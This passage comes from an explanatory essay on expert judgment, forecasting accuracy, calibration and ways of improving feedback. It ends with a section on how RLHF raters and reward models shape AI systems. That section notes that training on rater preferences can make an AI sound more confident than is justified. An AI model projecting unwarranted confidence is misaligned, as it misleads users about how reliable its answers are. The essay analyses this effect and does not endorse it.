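Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's book that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". They reasoned that the task must be at fault because experts had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. But the main comparison group was experts from other fields, who were hardly untrained. Two groups can also be equally accurate because both know something useful. If specialists and well-informed generalists use the same public cues, their equal accuracy is little evidence of how predictable politics is.

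Tetlock had also asked a few experts about the more distant future, and he could score their answers in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and changes to national borders. To give the forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly and have some known causes. They left out countries such as Iceland, which would have made the questions too easy.

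The table gives average Brier scores, so lower is better. The simple rule assigned every country the rate at which such changes occurred in the study. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, so the rule was a hard benchmark to beat.

| Subject and horizon | Simple rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
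| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasting errors grew with time for both nuclear weapons and borders, and about two and a half times as fast for borders. Some of that growth is unavoidable, because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. The simple rule's errors grew for the same reason, so the gap between the rule and the forecasters is a better guide to the forecasters' skill. At 25 years, specialists on nuclear weapons still had half the rule's error. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the rule's at 5 and 10 years, but only about a tenth lower at 25.

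The nuclear specialists were better than non-specialists at telling which countries would become nuclear powers. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that did and 9 per cent to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52 and 13 per cent. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

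These results contradict the claim that long-range political forecasting is impossible, but they give only limited grounds for optimism. Only four nuclear specialists took part in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and only three countries changed their status. The questions covered a quiet period, and the researchers admit they picked subjects on which forecasters might succeed. Kahneman and Klein's thought experiment about Hitler, Stalin and Mao still applies to questions that depend on particular people, such as who would be the American president in 2022, which nobody could have known in 1997.

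The specialists also cannot have learned their skill from feedback on 25-year forecasts, because a career is too short to include enough of them. They spent only about a minute on each country, but they had spent years studying which governments had weapons programmes, felt threatened and could resist foreign pressure. Knowledge of causes can evidently replace some practice when the causes change slowly. It did not for forecasts about borders, where specialists were no better than anyone else.

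Rare disasters are harder still to learn from. In 1997 the nuclear specialists estimated, on average, an 11 per cent chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters estimated 18 per cent. No such attack happened, so the specialists got the better score. But even if the true risk had been 5 per cent every year, there was about a 28 per cent chance that 25 years would pass without an attack.

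## Why confidence does not show who is skilled

The wealth advisers whose results had a year-to-year correlation of 0.01 considered themselves competent professionals, and the executives who set their bonuses agreed. Kahneman told both groups what he had found, and neither seemed troubled. One executive, driving him to the airport, defended his own record, saying "no one can take that away from me". The advisers found their own experience of making careful judgments far more convincing than a statistic.

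Most clients never see a table of correlations, so they may have to judge an adviser mainly by how sure the adviser sounds. Confidence would be a sensible guide to skill if skilled people felt sure of their judgments and unskilled people felt doubtful.

### Where the feeling of confidence comes from

A nurse's sense that an infant is ill and a student's first answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle both come to mind without any sign of their source. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it is correct or the product of a rough mental shortcut. People can check an intuition by thinking it through, but this takes effort, and they often don't bother because their first impulses are usually good enough.

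Confidence depends largely on how well the evidence fits together, and much less on how good the evidence is. In the earlier example of equal weights, three unrelated cues that were each weak predictors had a combined correlation of 0.52 with the outcome. If those cues had correlations of 0.9 with each other, their combined correlation with the outcome would be only 0.31. But a judge is likely to feel more confident with this worse evidence, because cues that nearly always agree make a more consistent story.

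An intuition can also answer a different question from the one the person was asked, which psychologists call attribute substitution. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student in her final year who could read fluently at the age of four. When asked to guess her grade point average, most people immediately think of a figure about as impressive as her early reading. They judge how advanced she was as a child and convert that judgment into a grade.

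The error is in the size of the prediction. Suppose Julie's reading put her two standard deviations above average, ahead of about 98 per cent of children, and early reading has a correlation of 0.3 with later grades. The best linear prediction for her grades is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 73 per cent of students. Someone who predicts grades in the top 2 per cent has in effect assumed a perfect correlation, but the prediction comes to mind without any sign of that assumption.

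People may also be wrong about what influenced them. If an experimenter first asks whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people think of Mercedes and BMWs and estimate a higher average price. If the first figure is $30,000, they are more likely to think of Volkswagens. Kahneman and Klein would expect estimates from people given the two figures to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the figures. People influenced in this way are quite confident in their estimates and deny that the first question affected them.

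### The officer candidates

Kahneman first noticed the problem in the 1950s, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. In one test, eight strangers without badges of rank had to carry a long log to a wall about six feet high, then all get over the wall without the log touching it or the ground. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who gave up and who lost his temper. After several such tests, they graded each candidate's leadership. They found this easy and rarely doubted their judgments about who would excel and who would fail.

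Every few months, the assessors compared their grades with the opinions of commanders at the officer training school. Their forecasts were better than blind guesses, "but not by much". This discouraged them for a while, but when they watched the next group of candidates, each one's true nature seemed as plain as ever. They knew that their predictions were nearly worthless in general and still believed each new one. Kahneman named this the illusion of validity, by analogy with visual illusions, which still look real to people who know they are false.

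The assessors had to predict how a man would perform over months of training and then in combat. They instead answered the easier question of how he had behaved during about an hour on an obstacle field. Who took the lead there could depend on chance, such as who was standing near the wall.

The figures may somewhat understate the assessors' skill. The assessors had already ruled out the weakest-looking candidates, so the commanders never saw the men whom the assessors may have judged most accurately. A correlation of 0.3 between grades and performance among all candidates would fall to about 0.19 among the better-graded half. Kahneman and his colleague accepted the poor results without raising this defence, yet their confidence hardly changed.

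The assessors in Kahneman's account had a different problem from the people in Einhorn and Hogarth's model, who become overconfident because they mostly see their successes. The assessors did learn of their failures, but only months later and as a statistic about a whole group, whereas their impression of each candidate was immediate and vivid. Kahneman's account is his memory of one job, so we can use it to illustrate the illusion but not to estimate how common it is.

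### How closely clinicians' confidence follows their accuracy

*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies from 1970 to 2011, in which 1,485 clinicians made judgments about matters such as diagnosis or the risk of violence and rated their confidence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24). If confidence and accuracy both follow a bell curve, the more confident of two randomly chosen clinicians would be the more accurate about 55 per cent of the time, with a range of 52 to 58 per cent across that interval.

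A patient choosing between two clinicians would gain very little from picking the one who seemed surer. Miller and colleagues still present the result as fairly good news, because earlier writers had assumed an even weaker relationship. It may be a little stronger than 0.15, since they found signs that small studies were more likely to be published if they found a weak or negative relationship. Confidence was also no worse a guide than experience, which gave clinicians an advantage of about 53 per cent on a similar measure.

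About half of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. Confidence was more closely related to accuracy when the problem was common and when clinicians worked from written materials. The relationship was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments, so repetition alone evidently does not teach them when to trust themselves.

### Weather forecasters and physicians

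The correlation between confidence and accuracy does not measure whether people are too confident in general. If one clinician is 95 per cent sure and right 70 per cent of the time, and another is 85 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time, the surer one is more accurate, but both are overconfident by 25 percentage points. Researchers detect overconfidence by measuring calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove correct. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90 per cent confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70 per cent of the time.

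Weather forecasters do much better. Murphy and Winkler (1977) described results in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* in which it rained on 90 per cent of the occasions when forecasters had given a 90 per cent chance of rain. The forecasters' temperature predictions were reliable too. But good calibration does not prove great skill. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance every day will be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which days will be wet.

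Physicians can learn much of what symptoms mean without learning to estimate the probability of a disease accurately. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981) examined physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians responded sensibly to how much each symptom's presence or absence revealed, and they seemed to take proper account of how common pneumonia was. But they overestimated the probability that their patients had it.

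Feedback is the obvious explanation for the difference. A forecaster makes a prediction every day and finds out within 24 hours whether it rained, and the forecast cannot affect the weather. Physicians get less complete feedback. Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, found that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray for patients they already thought likely to have pneumonia, so they would learn less about the others.

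Yet missing X-rays don't easily explain why the estimates were too high. The patients with the highest estimates were the most likely to be X-rayed, so physicians had the best chance of discovering their mistakes in those cases. A physician also has reason to fear missing pneumonia more than raising a false alarm, and may give a high probability to justify being careful. A forecaster has less reason to inflate a probability in this way.

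Forecasters also have far more practice than physicians at stating probabilities. According to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984), the US National Weather Service has routinely issued probability forecasts to the public since 1965, and by the 1980s it was also producing statistical forecasts for many variables. A physician can go through a whole career without having to state the probability of a diagnosis, such as a 30 per cent chance of pneumonia.

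In 1981, Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed research on calibration, and Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023) reproduces their summary. They found overconfidence in most tasks, and more of it in harder ones. Some data suggested that weather forecasters avoided it when estimating quantities such as tomorrow's high temperature, but the reviewers could not tell whether training, experience, special instructions or the quantities themselves explained this. Larrick and Feiler add that experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses are also well calibrated. Both groups get quick, clear results, which supports the feedback explanation, but they also practise thinking in odds.

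### Skill in some tasks and not in others

If confidence is a poor guide, a person's profession might seem a better one. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that admirers and critics of expertise were both right but had given incomplete accounts. Kahneman and Klein report how his review sorted the professions:

| Performance of experienced professionals | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
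| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good in some tasks, poor in others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Psychiatrists study for about as long as astronomers, so length of training does not distinguish the first two groups. Experts in the successful professions mostly judge things, while those in the unsuccessful ones mostly try to predict what people will do. Shanteau also thought it helped if the thing being judged stayed the same. A soil sample does not change while an expert examines it, but a defendant may behave differently after leaving court. Stability can't be essential, though, because weather forecasters do well even though the weather changes constantly.

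The professions in the last row are the most revealing because the same people, with the same training, succeed at one task and fail at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in professional life. Auditors can be expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable (money customers owe a company) but do much less well with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. This example comes from a personal communication from Shanteau, not a published comparison, but the account of feedback makes it plausible. An auditor can check an unpaid bill by asking the customer. Fraud is rarer, the people who commit it try to hide it, and an auditor who misses it may never find out.

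Even weather forecasters are better at some tasks than others, predicting hail less successfully than temperature or rain. Similarly, some fund managers buy shares well but sell them badly. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, therefore argue that we should assess experts on the specific tasks they perform and not on their field as a whole.

Kahneman regards fractionated expertise as one cause of the illusion of validity. A psychotherapist may get plenty of feedback on how a patient reacts within a session, but feedback on how the patient will be doing in several years is late, sparse and ambiguous. The therapist's justified confidence about the session can easily extend to the long-term forecast, which draws on the same knowledge of the patient. Neither the professional nor an observer can easily see where the skill ends.

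### Examining the task and the judge's history

Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by the environment it came from and the person's history of learning in that environment. Kahneman thinks, for example, that anaesthesiologists have a better chance of developing good intuitions than radiologists because they discover their mistakes more quickly and clearly. An anaesthesiologist can see a patient react within minutes, while a radiologist may never hear what happened to the patient after the scan.

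Questions about an expert's experience have to be about the particular judgment being made. A company deciding whether to trust an auditor's feeling that its accounts are honest should ask how many frauds the auditor has encountered, and how the auditor would have learned about frauds that looked like honest accounts, rather than how long the auditor has been in the profession. If the auditor has encountered only two frauds and would probably never have learned about the ones that looked honest, the company should give little weight to the auditor's certainty.

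Colleagues' opinions about who is skilled can also mislead. Burgman, McBride and colleagues had experts predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who was best, but their rankings were a poor guide to actual performance. This weakens the case for identifying experts by peer recognition, as naturalistic researchers do.

Klein has a more favourable impression of experts' self-knowledge. The experts he has studied seem less prone to overconfidence, perhaps partly because overconfidence puts them at personal risk. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. A structural engineer knows that some problems need a chemical engineer, or another structural engineer who works with different materials. Klein also thinks real expertise includes the ability to notice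 that a situation is abnormal, as the fire officer did when he ordered his crew out of the burning house.

Kahneman and Klein reconcile this with their warning about confidence by distinguishing two abilities. Experts can be very good at noticing something odd in a situation, as the officer did with the fire. It is much harder to notice that one's own judgment rests on a weak shortcut, and Kahneman and Klein see no sign that experts are skilled at it.

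Klein's observation is also of limited use to an outsider. A practitioner's confidence may well deserve some weight in a trade with clear feedback and real penalties for error, but an outsider first has to check that the trade has both. Kahneman advises believing experts who admit that they are uncertain, but looking for independent evidence before believing those who are sure.

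## Ways of improving feedback and what they achieved

An organisation that cannot judge its experts by their confidence can try to give them better feedback. How it does this has to depend on what is wrong with the feedback they get now. Recording results helps people who would otherwise never find out whether they were right, but a lender cannot learn from such records whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid their loans.

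### Therapists who could see their results

Psychotherapists tend to overestimate how much they help. In *Progress Feedback and the OQ System*, Lambert calls this optimism a serious problem because therapists then fail to notice patients who are not improving or are getting worse. An obvious remedy is to measure how patients are doing and show the therapist the results.

The counselling centre of a large American university collected such measurements for 18 years. Before each session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, their relationships and how they were coping with work or study. Therapists could see the scores immediately and use them as they wished. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) analysed the results of 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. Its lead author is Simon Goldberg, not the Lewis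 Goldberg who studied the MMPI judges.

The therapy worked, with patients improving by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, but therapists did not get better at it. Their patients' average improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations a year, or about one fewer successful treatment in every 148. This decline is too small to matter much in practice. Harder cases probably don't explain it, because the centre mostly assigned patients to whichever therapist had a free slot, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how distressed patients were at the start. FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a 2022 study by Germer and colleagues found largely no link between experience and outcomes.

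These therapists had feedback, so a lack of it cannot explain why they didn't improve. A more likely reason is that a therapist's average score is a poor measure of the therapist's effectiveness. Differences between therapists explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in patients' improvement. The median therapist in the study had 19 patients. With that many patients, chance would typically move the average by about 0.25 standard deviations, while therapists' true averages differed by only about 0.11.

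The same noise affects the study's most encouraging figure, that 39 per cent of therapists improved over time, because many of the individual trends were estimated from very few patients. The researchers' main statistical model allows for this. If therapists' true trends follow a bell curve, the model implies that about a quarter of them improved.

Simon Goldberg and other colleagues found a better result at a second agency. *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, a Society of Clinical Psychology article by three of the researchers, compares the two agencies. Both tracked outcomes, but supervisors at the second routinely reviewed them with therapists. Every two weeks, staff could also meet an outside consultant to discuss patients who were not progressing and choose particular skills to work on, such as building a better relationship with the patient. This is a form of deliberate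 practice, or repeated work on a specific weakness with feedback. Therapists' outcomes improved by a small but statistically significant amount, and the agency's overall improvement did not seem to come from hiring better therapists or losing weaker ones.

The comparison suggests that therapists need help to learn from their scores, but it covers only two agencies, and the second changed several things at once. Other evidence has similar limits. *The Role of Deliberate Practice* (Chow et al., 2015) found that time spent on improving skills predicted clients' outcomes and years of experience did not, but this analysis covered only 17 therapists, and those who practised most may also have been more motivated. *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service* (James, Saxon and Barkham, 2024) reports, from a case study of one English service, that tailored feedback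 is a feasible way to improve outcomes and narrow the differences between practitioners.

There is much stronger evidence that tracking helps the patients whose scores the therapist sees. Miller, Hubble and colleagues count more than a dozen randomised trials in its favour in *Beyond Measures and Monitoring*, and Lambert reports that the benefit goes to patients at risk of a bad result. A warning that one patient is getting worse is useful even if the therapist's overall average is mostly noise, because the therapist can change that patient's treatment. But this doesn't mean the therapist will be better at spotting the next such patient without a warning.

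AI can now play the patient, which makes practice much cheaper. In a 2025 experiment, Ryan Louie and colleagues had 94 novice counsellors practise with an AI patient, and randomly chose some of them to receive AI-written feedback. Those with feedback got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said, by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations. Those who only practised did not improve at either skill and became less empathetic. The experiment did not measure whether real clients did better. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* describes a randomised trial that should help answer that question. Its researchers plan to test deliberate practice and structured feedback separately and together, then follow the trainees into their work with outpatients.

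### Scoring vague forecasts

Political experts get little useful feedback from vague predictions. To get better feedback, they need to state a probability and a deadline, and someone has to score the result, for example with the Brier score. The original version of this score is the sum of the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a yes-or-no forecast can score from 0 (perfect) to 2. Under this version, the scores given earlier for the nuclear and border forecasts would be twice as large.

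Suppose Ann gives an event a 90 per cent chance and Bob gives it 60 per cent. If it happens, Ann scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 and Bob scores 0.32. If it doesn't, Ann scores 1.62 and Bob 0.72. One event isn't enough to tell which of them is the better forecaster. If they make the same forecasts for ten events and seven happen, Ann averages 0.50 and Bob averages 0.44. Bob's average is better because his 60 per cent was closer to the 70 per cent of events that happened. Someone who said 70 per cent every time would have done best, with 0.42.

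The scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a worse score from giving any higher or lower figure.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, began a forecasting tournament between five university-based teams. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, used the tournament to run experiments on thousands of volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which participants forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

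The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared information and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in teams of their own.

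The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Always answering 50 per cent to a yes-or-no question would score 0.50.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
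| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training had a modest effect, though an impressive one for 45 minutes' work. The project repeated the experiment for two more years, and trained people scored between 6 and 12 per cent better than untrained people each year. Working in teams helped more, and this seems to be because team members could discuss their forecasts. In the last week of the first year, untrained teams scored 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.31 for people working alone. Untrained people who could see other forecasts but not discuss them scored 0.30, hardly better than those working alone.

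Selection produced the largest gap. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the superforecasters kept their advantage for two years running. If they had only been lucky in the first year, their advantage should have shrunk in the second, as it did for most of the successful fund managers. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also describes accuracy as a stable trait. But all the superforecasters worked in elite teams, so we can't tell how much of their advantage came from their own ability and how much from working with each other.

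It is also unclear how much they learned from being scored, because every participant could see their own Brier score and there was no unscored group for comparison. People who had taken part in earlier years were not significantly more accurate. The tournaments are good evidence that scores can identify skilled forecasters, but much weaker evidence that scoring improves skill.

The effects of training and teams are also disputed. Participants could choose which questions to answer and when, and someone who picks easy questions and waits for more news will look more accurate. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that, after controlling for these choices, the effects of training and teams on underlying ability shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the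 Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts well is part of the skill, and proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions over the same period.

The original analysis partly addressed this problem by comparing people with others who had answered the same question. The benefits remained after allowing for when people made their first forecast and how often they updated it. But the analysis could not rule out that people chose questions they knew about. Intelligence analysts usually have to answer the questions the government asks, so the proposed experiment would be a better test for their work.

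All of this evidence comes from short-range forecasts. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and never for more than 418. Even over these periods, accuracy depended heavily on how close a question was to closing. Untrained individuals in a question's last week were about as accurate as superforecasters in its first. We can infer little from these results about forecasts ten years ahead, for which nobody could collect enough scores to identify the best forecasters in time to use their forecasts.

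AI systems now compete on similar questions, and their results show another limit of scoring. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the benchmark ForecastBench, which gives forecasters the current price on questions taken from prediction markets. Of the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none was reliably better. Someone who copies a good source will score well. That is fine for a client who only wants an accurate forecast, but a score earned by copying is poor feedback for someone learning to forecast.

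### Practising on simulated and past cases

Simulations can give people experience of rare or slow events. Hogarth and Emre Soyer gave people probability problems that most people get wrong, and let them watch simulated outcomes one after another before answering. Hogarth and colleagues report that the participants' judgments became quite accurate and that the participants were confident in them.

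Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and a test detects 80 per cent of them but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 patients, the test will be positive for eight who are ill and 99 who are healthy, so a patient who tests positive has about a 7 per cent chance of having the disease. Many people would guess that such a patient probably has it. A simulation could show a series of patients with positive tests and reveal whether each one was ill. After about 50 patients, a user would have noticed, without doing any algebra, that very few were ill.

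However, the designer had to know the 1 per cent figure. In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have the disease, a positive test means a 47 per cent chance of illness. The simulation would be a kind environment for the cases it was built on but a wicked one for this clinic, where a doctor trained on it would badly underestimate the danger, probably with confidence.

A library of past cases with known answers avoids some of this guesswork because the cases are real. Radiologists use sets of old scans for which later tests showed who had cancer. If five women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, a radiologist would have to read about 4,000 scans at work to see as many cancers as a set with 20 contains. Radiologists who use the set also find out which cancers they missed, which might take years at work.

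The library has to contain far more disease than the clinic does to be efficient, and this changes how people read the scans. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe tested the effect in 2013 by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the women had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. A good result on a test set may therefore overstate how many cancers the same person catches at work. Hiding known cases in the daily workload, as these researchers did, gives more realistic feedback but takes longer.

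That experiment measured performance, not learning, so it doesn't show how much training on a library helps with real patients. Practising on cases with known answers doesn't guarantee learning either, as Rorer and Goldberg's judges found after 4,000 practice diagnoses. A library probably works best when it also explains what to look for, as the programme that taught nurses the early signs of infection in infants did.

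### Accepting some cases at random

A lender that sees results only for the loans it approved can address this gap directly by approving some applicants it would normally reject and seeing whether they repay. Neither scoring nor practice helps with this problem.

Suppose a lender earns $100 on each $1,000 loan that is repaid and loses the full $1,000 on each default. It breaks even if about 9 per cent of borrowers default. The lender then makes loans to 100 applicants picked at random from 1,000 it has rejected. If 30 default, it loses $30,000 and earns $7,000 from the others, so the experiment costs $23,000 and confirms that the lender was right to reject these people. If only five default, it makes $4,500 and has good reason to suspect that it has been too strict. The experiment is therefore expensive mainly when the lender's judgment was already good.

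The lender has to choose at random which rejected applicants get loans. If loan officers pick the 100 most promising, the lender will learn little about the other 900. The officers also have to treat these borrowers like any others, or the difference in treatment will affect the outcome.

In 1979 the University of Texas medical school in Houston ran something close to this experiment by accident. It had already chosen its 150 new students when the state legislature told it to take 50 more, and most of the applicants still available were ones it had ranked near the bottom after interviews. DeVaul and colleagues reported in 1987 that the students added later did about as well as the original 150. The interviewers' rankings had apparently added very little, and the school could not have learned this by admitting only the students it wanted. But all of these applicants had been good enough to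 get an interview, so the result doesn't suggest that the school could have admitted just anyone.

In some professions, testing predictions would cause unacceptable harm. A parole board can't release prisoners it considers dangerous just to check its predictions. It could randomly choose which borderline prisoners to release, but it would then learn only about those cases.

### Imagining that a plan has failed

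A company may merge with a rival only once, so its executives can't learn from a series of results. Gary Klein devised the premortem for decisions like this. Before a team commits to a plan, the leader asks everyone to imagine that it has failed badly. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, and the team then discusses them and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. People with doubts often keep quiet once a group has made up its mind, and the exercise makes it acceptable to voice them.

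The evidence for the premortem is encouraging but limited. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened than when they treated it as possible. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did.

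Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and neither experiment tested whether plans succeed more often after a premortem. A premortem can bring out worries that team members had kept to themselves, but it draws only on what the team already knows.

### What better feedback cannot repair

Many faults in feedback persist mostly because nobody has made the effort to fix them. Fund managers can track how shares perform after selling them, and forecasters can record their forecasts and compare them with what happened. It is harder to learn how rejected cases would have turned out, because someone has to accept some cases they believe they should reject.

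When outcomes take years to arrive, as with a 25-year forecast, it may be possible to give feedback sooner by scoring predictions of events along the way, such as whether a country has started to enrich uranium. This helps only if the early events predict the final outcome, and checking that means waiting for enough final outcomes.

Better feedback cannot make an unpredictable outcome predictable. People trained on a simulated stock market in which a certain ratio identifies winning shares would probably learn to use the ratio, but it would not help them in a real market. Accurate scores for their picks would at least show them that they had no skill at picking shares, and they could stop paying for advice on which to buy.

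## What people who rate AI outputs can learn from their work

Companies pay many thousands of people to rate the outputs of AI systems, and these raters may never get accurate feedback on their judgments. They get plenty of practice, but it makes them better judges only if the outputs contain reliable signs of quality and the raters find out when they have misread those signs.

### How ratings train a model

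The best-known use of ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model gives two answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the better one. The developer collects many of these comparisons and uses them to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. As the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, the usual equation is one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

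probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters choose each answer half the time, the two scores are equal. If they choose one answer 75 per cent of the time, its score is about 1.1 higher. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

None of these steps tests whether the preferred answer was right. If raters tend to choose confident answers, the reward model will give confident answers high scores, and training will make the AI sound more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified.

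A computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is correct, and developers can train models on those results without raters. Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer to check against. Raters therefore tend to get the tasks where good feedback is hardest to find.

### How rating is done now

Varsha Bansal interviewed ten people who had rated Google's AI products through a contractor, for a Guardian report that Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One of them described seeing a prompt and two responses, choosing the one that better fitted the guidelines, and marking any violations. Another said her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. In December 2024, Google told its contractors that raters could no longer skip prompts outside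 their expertise. Raters had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google says the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models.

Complaints like these seem to be common. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 American data workers, in which 87 per cent said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union helped run the survey, so it may have overrepresented dissatisfied workers.

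Developers hire professionals to set standards as well as apply them. For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. Some write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. Others grade the rubrics, use them to grade answers, or write a "golden output", the ideal answer to a prompt. Time pressure affects this work too. One retail expert's target fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half.

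The most careful rating on record was probably done for OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional work, described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The graders had at least four years' experience in the relevant occupation, and the project's experts averaged 14. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. They compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

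Few projects can afford that, so AI systems now do much of the grading. In OpenAI's medical test, HealthBench, each rubric item has a positive or negative point value, and a grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). A model can then apply the physicians' standards. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1 applied 41,180 such criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written summaries of medical information. Other projects have an AI judge compare two pieces of work directly. The instructions for one such judge, printed in *WorkFactory* (2026), tell it to inspect both before comparing them and not to favour either because of its position.

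### What tells a rater that a rating was wrong

None of these accounts describes raters finding out what happened to someone who followed the advice they had rated. Their feedback comes from other people's opinions. At Google's contractor, a second rater judged the same responses, and the two met if they disagreed. One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing the rating. The rater who gave way would have learned little about which rating was right.

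A reference answer avoids that problem, but raters can learn its mistakes. Suppose that each item asks whether an answer is acceptable, that the reference is right 90 per cent of the time, and that a very good rater is right 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 14 of every 100 items. The rater will be right on 9.5 of those 14, so about two-thirds of the "corrections" will be wrong. Someone who learns to copy the reference perfectly will agree with it 100 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the very good rater, but will be right only 90 per cent of the time.

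Reference answers are still useful. A rater who is right 70 per cent of the time would do much better by copying answers that are right 90 per cent of the time. But agreement with the reference answers measures how well a rater has learned the standard they set, and somebody has to establish separately that the standard is good.

Projects often judge their graders by agreement alone. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested an AI grader on judgments that physicians had made for HealthBench. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the grader scored 0.698 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. The grader is therefore a reasonable substitute for another physician. However, if the physicians share a mistaken belief, a grader that makes the same mistake will score higher than one that doesn't.

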